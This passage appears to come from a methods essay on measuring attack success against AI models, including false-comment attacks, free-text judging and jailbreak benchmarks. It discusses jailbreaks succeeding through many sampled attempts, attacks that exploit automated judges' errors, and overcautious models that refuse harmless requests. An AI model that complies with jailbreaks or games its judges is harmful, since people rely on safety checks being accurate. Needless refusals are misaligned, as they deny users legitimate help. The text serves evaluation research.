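Comparisons within one model are the safest. Jev 1.14 failed 17.6% of its tasks after a false answer and 73.1% after a false reading. Both figures come from the same 1,389 tasks, so luck should add about the same amount to each.

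Jev 1.14 and Luna Decisions also differ in ways that neither run-to-run variation nor having been right on different tasks can explain. Both models must have answered at least 1,086 of the same tasks correctly. If they shared exactly 1,086, a false answer made Jev 1.14 fail at most 244 of them and Luna Decisions at least 631. A false reading reversed the order, making Jev 1.14 fail at least 713 and Luna Decisions at most 539. Both gaps would be wider if the models shared more correct tasks.

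Jev 1.13 and Luna Decisions can't be ranked on false answers. Luna Decisions does slightly better on the tasks each model first got right (60.0% against 61.4%), but slightly worse on the headline measure (63.0% against 62.5%), and chance could account for either gap. Luna Decisions also got 21.0% of the clean tasks wrong, so many of its correct answers may have been lucky. A single clean rerun of all 1,440 tasks would show how many.

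Li and colleagues also report a "two-shot" rate, which counts a task as broken if either false comment worked, and which averages 81.2%. Its control would be to rerun each task twice on the clean input, counting the task as broken if the model fails either time.

### Free-text answers

Open-ended answers add a second source of variation, because a person or a model has to decide whether each answer is right. *SoundBreak* includes a test in which models describe videos in their own words. A language model judges each answer, and a change from "correct" to "incorrect" counts as a successful attack. The verdict could change because of the attack, because the model worded its answer differently, or because the judge was inconsistent.

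This may have affected the results. Seven versions of the attack had success rates between 41.5% and 59.5% on the free-text test, but only 7.9% to 13.8% on short questions about music. A high rate of changed verdicts without any attack would produce this pattern, but so would free-text answers being easier to disrupt. Only a no-attack rerun with the same judge could distinguish between these explanations.

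### Refusals have no clean correct label

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. The obvious counterpart to a correct clean answer is a refusal of the plain request, so a common-correct set would contain the requests that every model refuses when asked directly. The analysis of jailbreak success rates in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows where this filter would have problems, though the paper doesn't propose it.

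In one re-examined study of 160 supposedly harmful requests, the unaltered requests already "succeeded" 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat and 52% on Vicuna 7B. Filtering on those two models alone would leave between about 27 and 77 requests that both refused.

But complying with a request isn't always a mistake. The 160 requests include a question about using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found one that clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven borderline cases and two that clearly didn't break it. If every model in the pool is overcautious and refuses a harmless request, the filter keeps that request, and a jailbreak that gets a harmless answer counts as a success. To avoid this, someone has to check beforehand that the requests are harmful.

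Requiring several clean refusals helps less than requiring several correct answers to an exam question. Suppose a model complies with a request 1% of the time. It will refuse in all three clean runs 97% of the time, yet an attacker who samples 392 responses has a 98% chance that at least one complies. The number 392 comes from a published comparison in which one method scored 89%, counting a success if any of 392 responses succeeded, and another scored 31% with a single response per request.

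The control therefore has to allow as many attempts with the unaltered request as the attack gets. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, at a setting that makes its answers highly random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 88% with a different judge. Keeping only the requests that the model refused all 50 times would have left about 27.

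*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) takes up their distinction between rates that answer different questions, as with 392 attempts against one, and rates that measure the same thing badly. The second problem comes from the judge. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate is on average

**(share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − α).**

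In one example, two systems have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The measured rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. Filtering on clean refusals can't correct this, since the same judge scores the attacked responses.

A no-attack rerun would reveal some of these false alarms, but not those that the attack causes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy often fell close to chance. It also found that many attacks raise their scores by exploiting the judge's mistakes without producing harmful content. The test was hard because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already marked as harmful. They agreed with that judge in 1,437 cases, or 22%, by the paper's counts. Judges probably do better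 on ordinary refusals, so a judge that looks reliable in the clean run may still fail on the attacked responses. An evaluator therefore needs human labels for a sample of attacked responses from each model.
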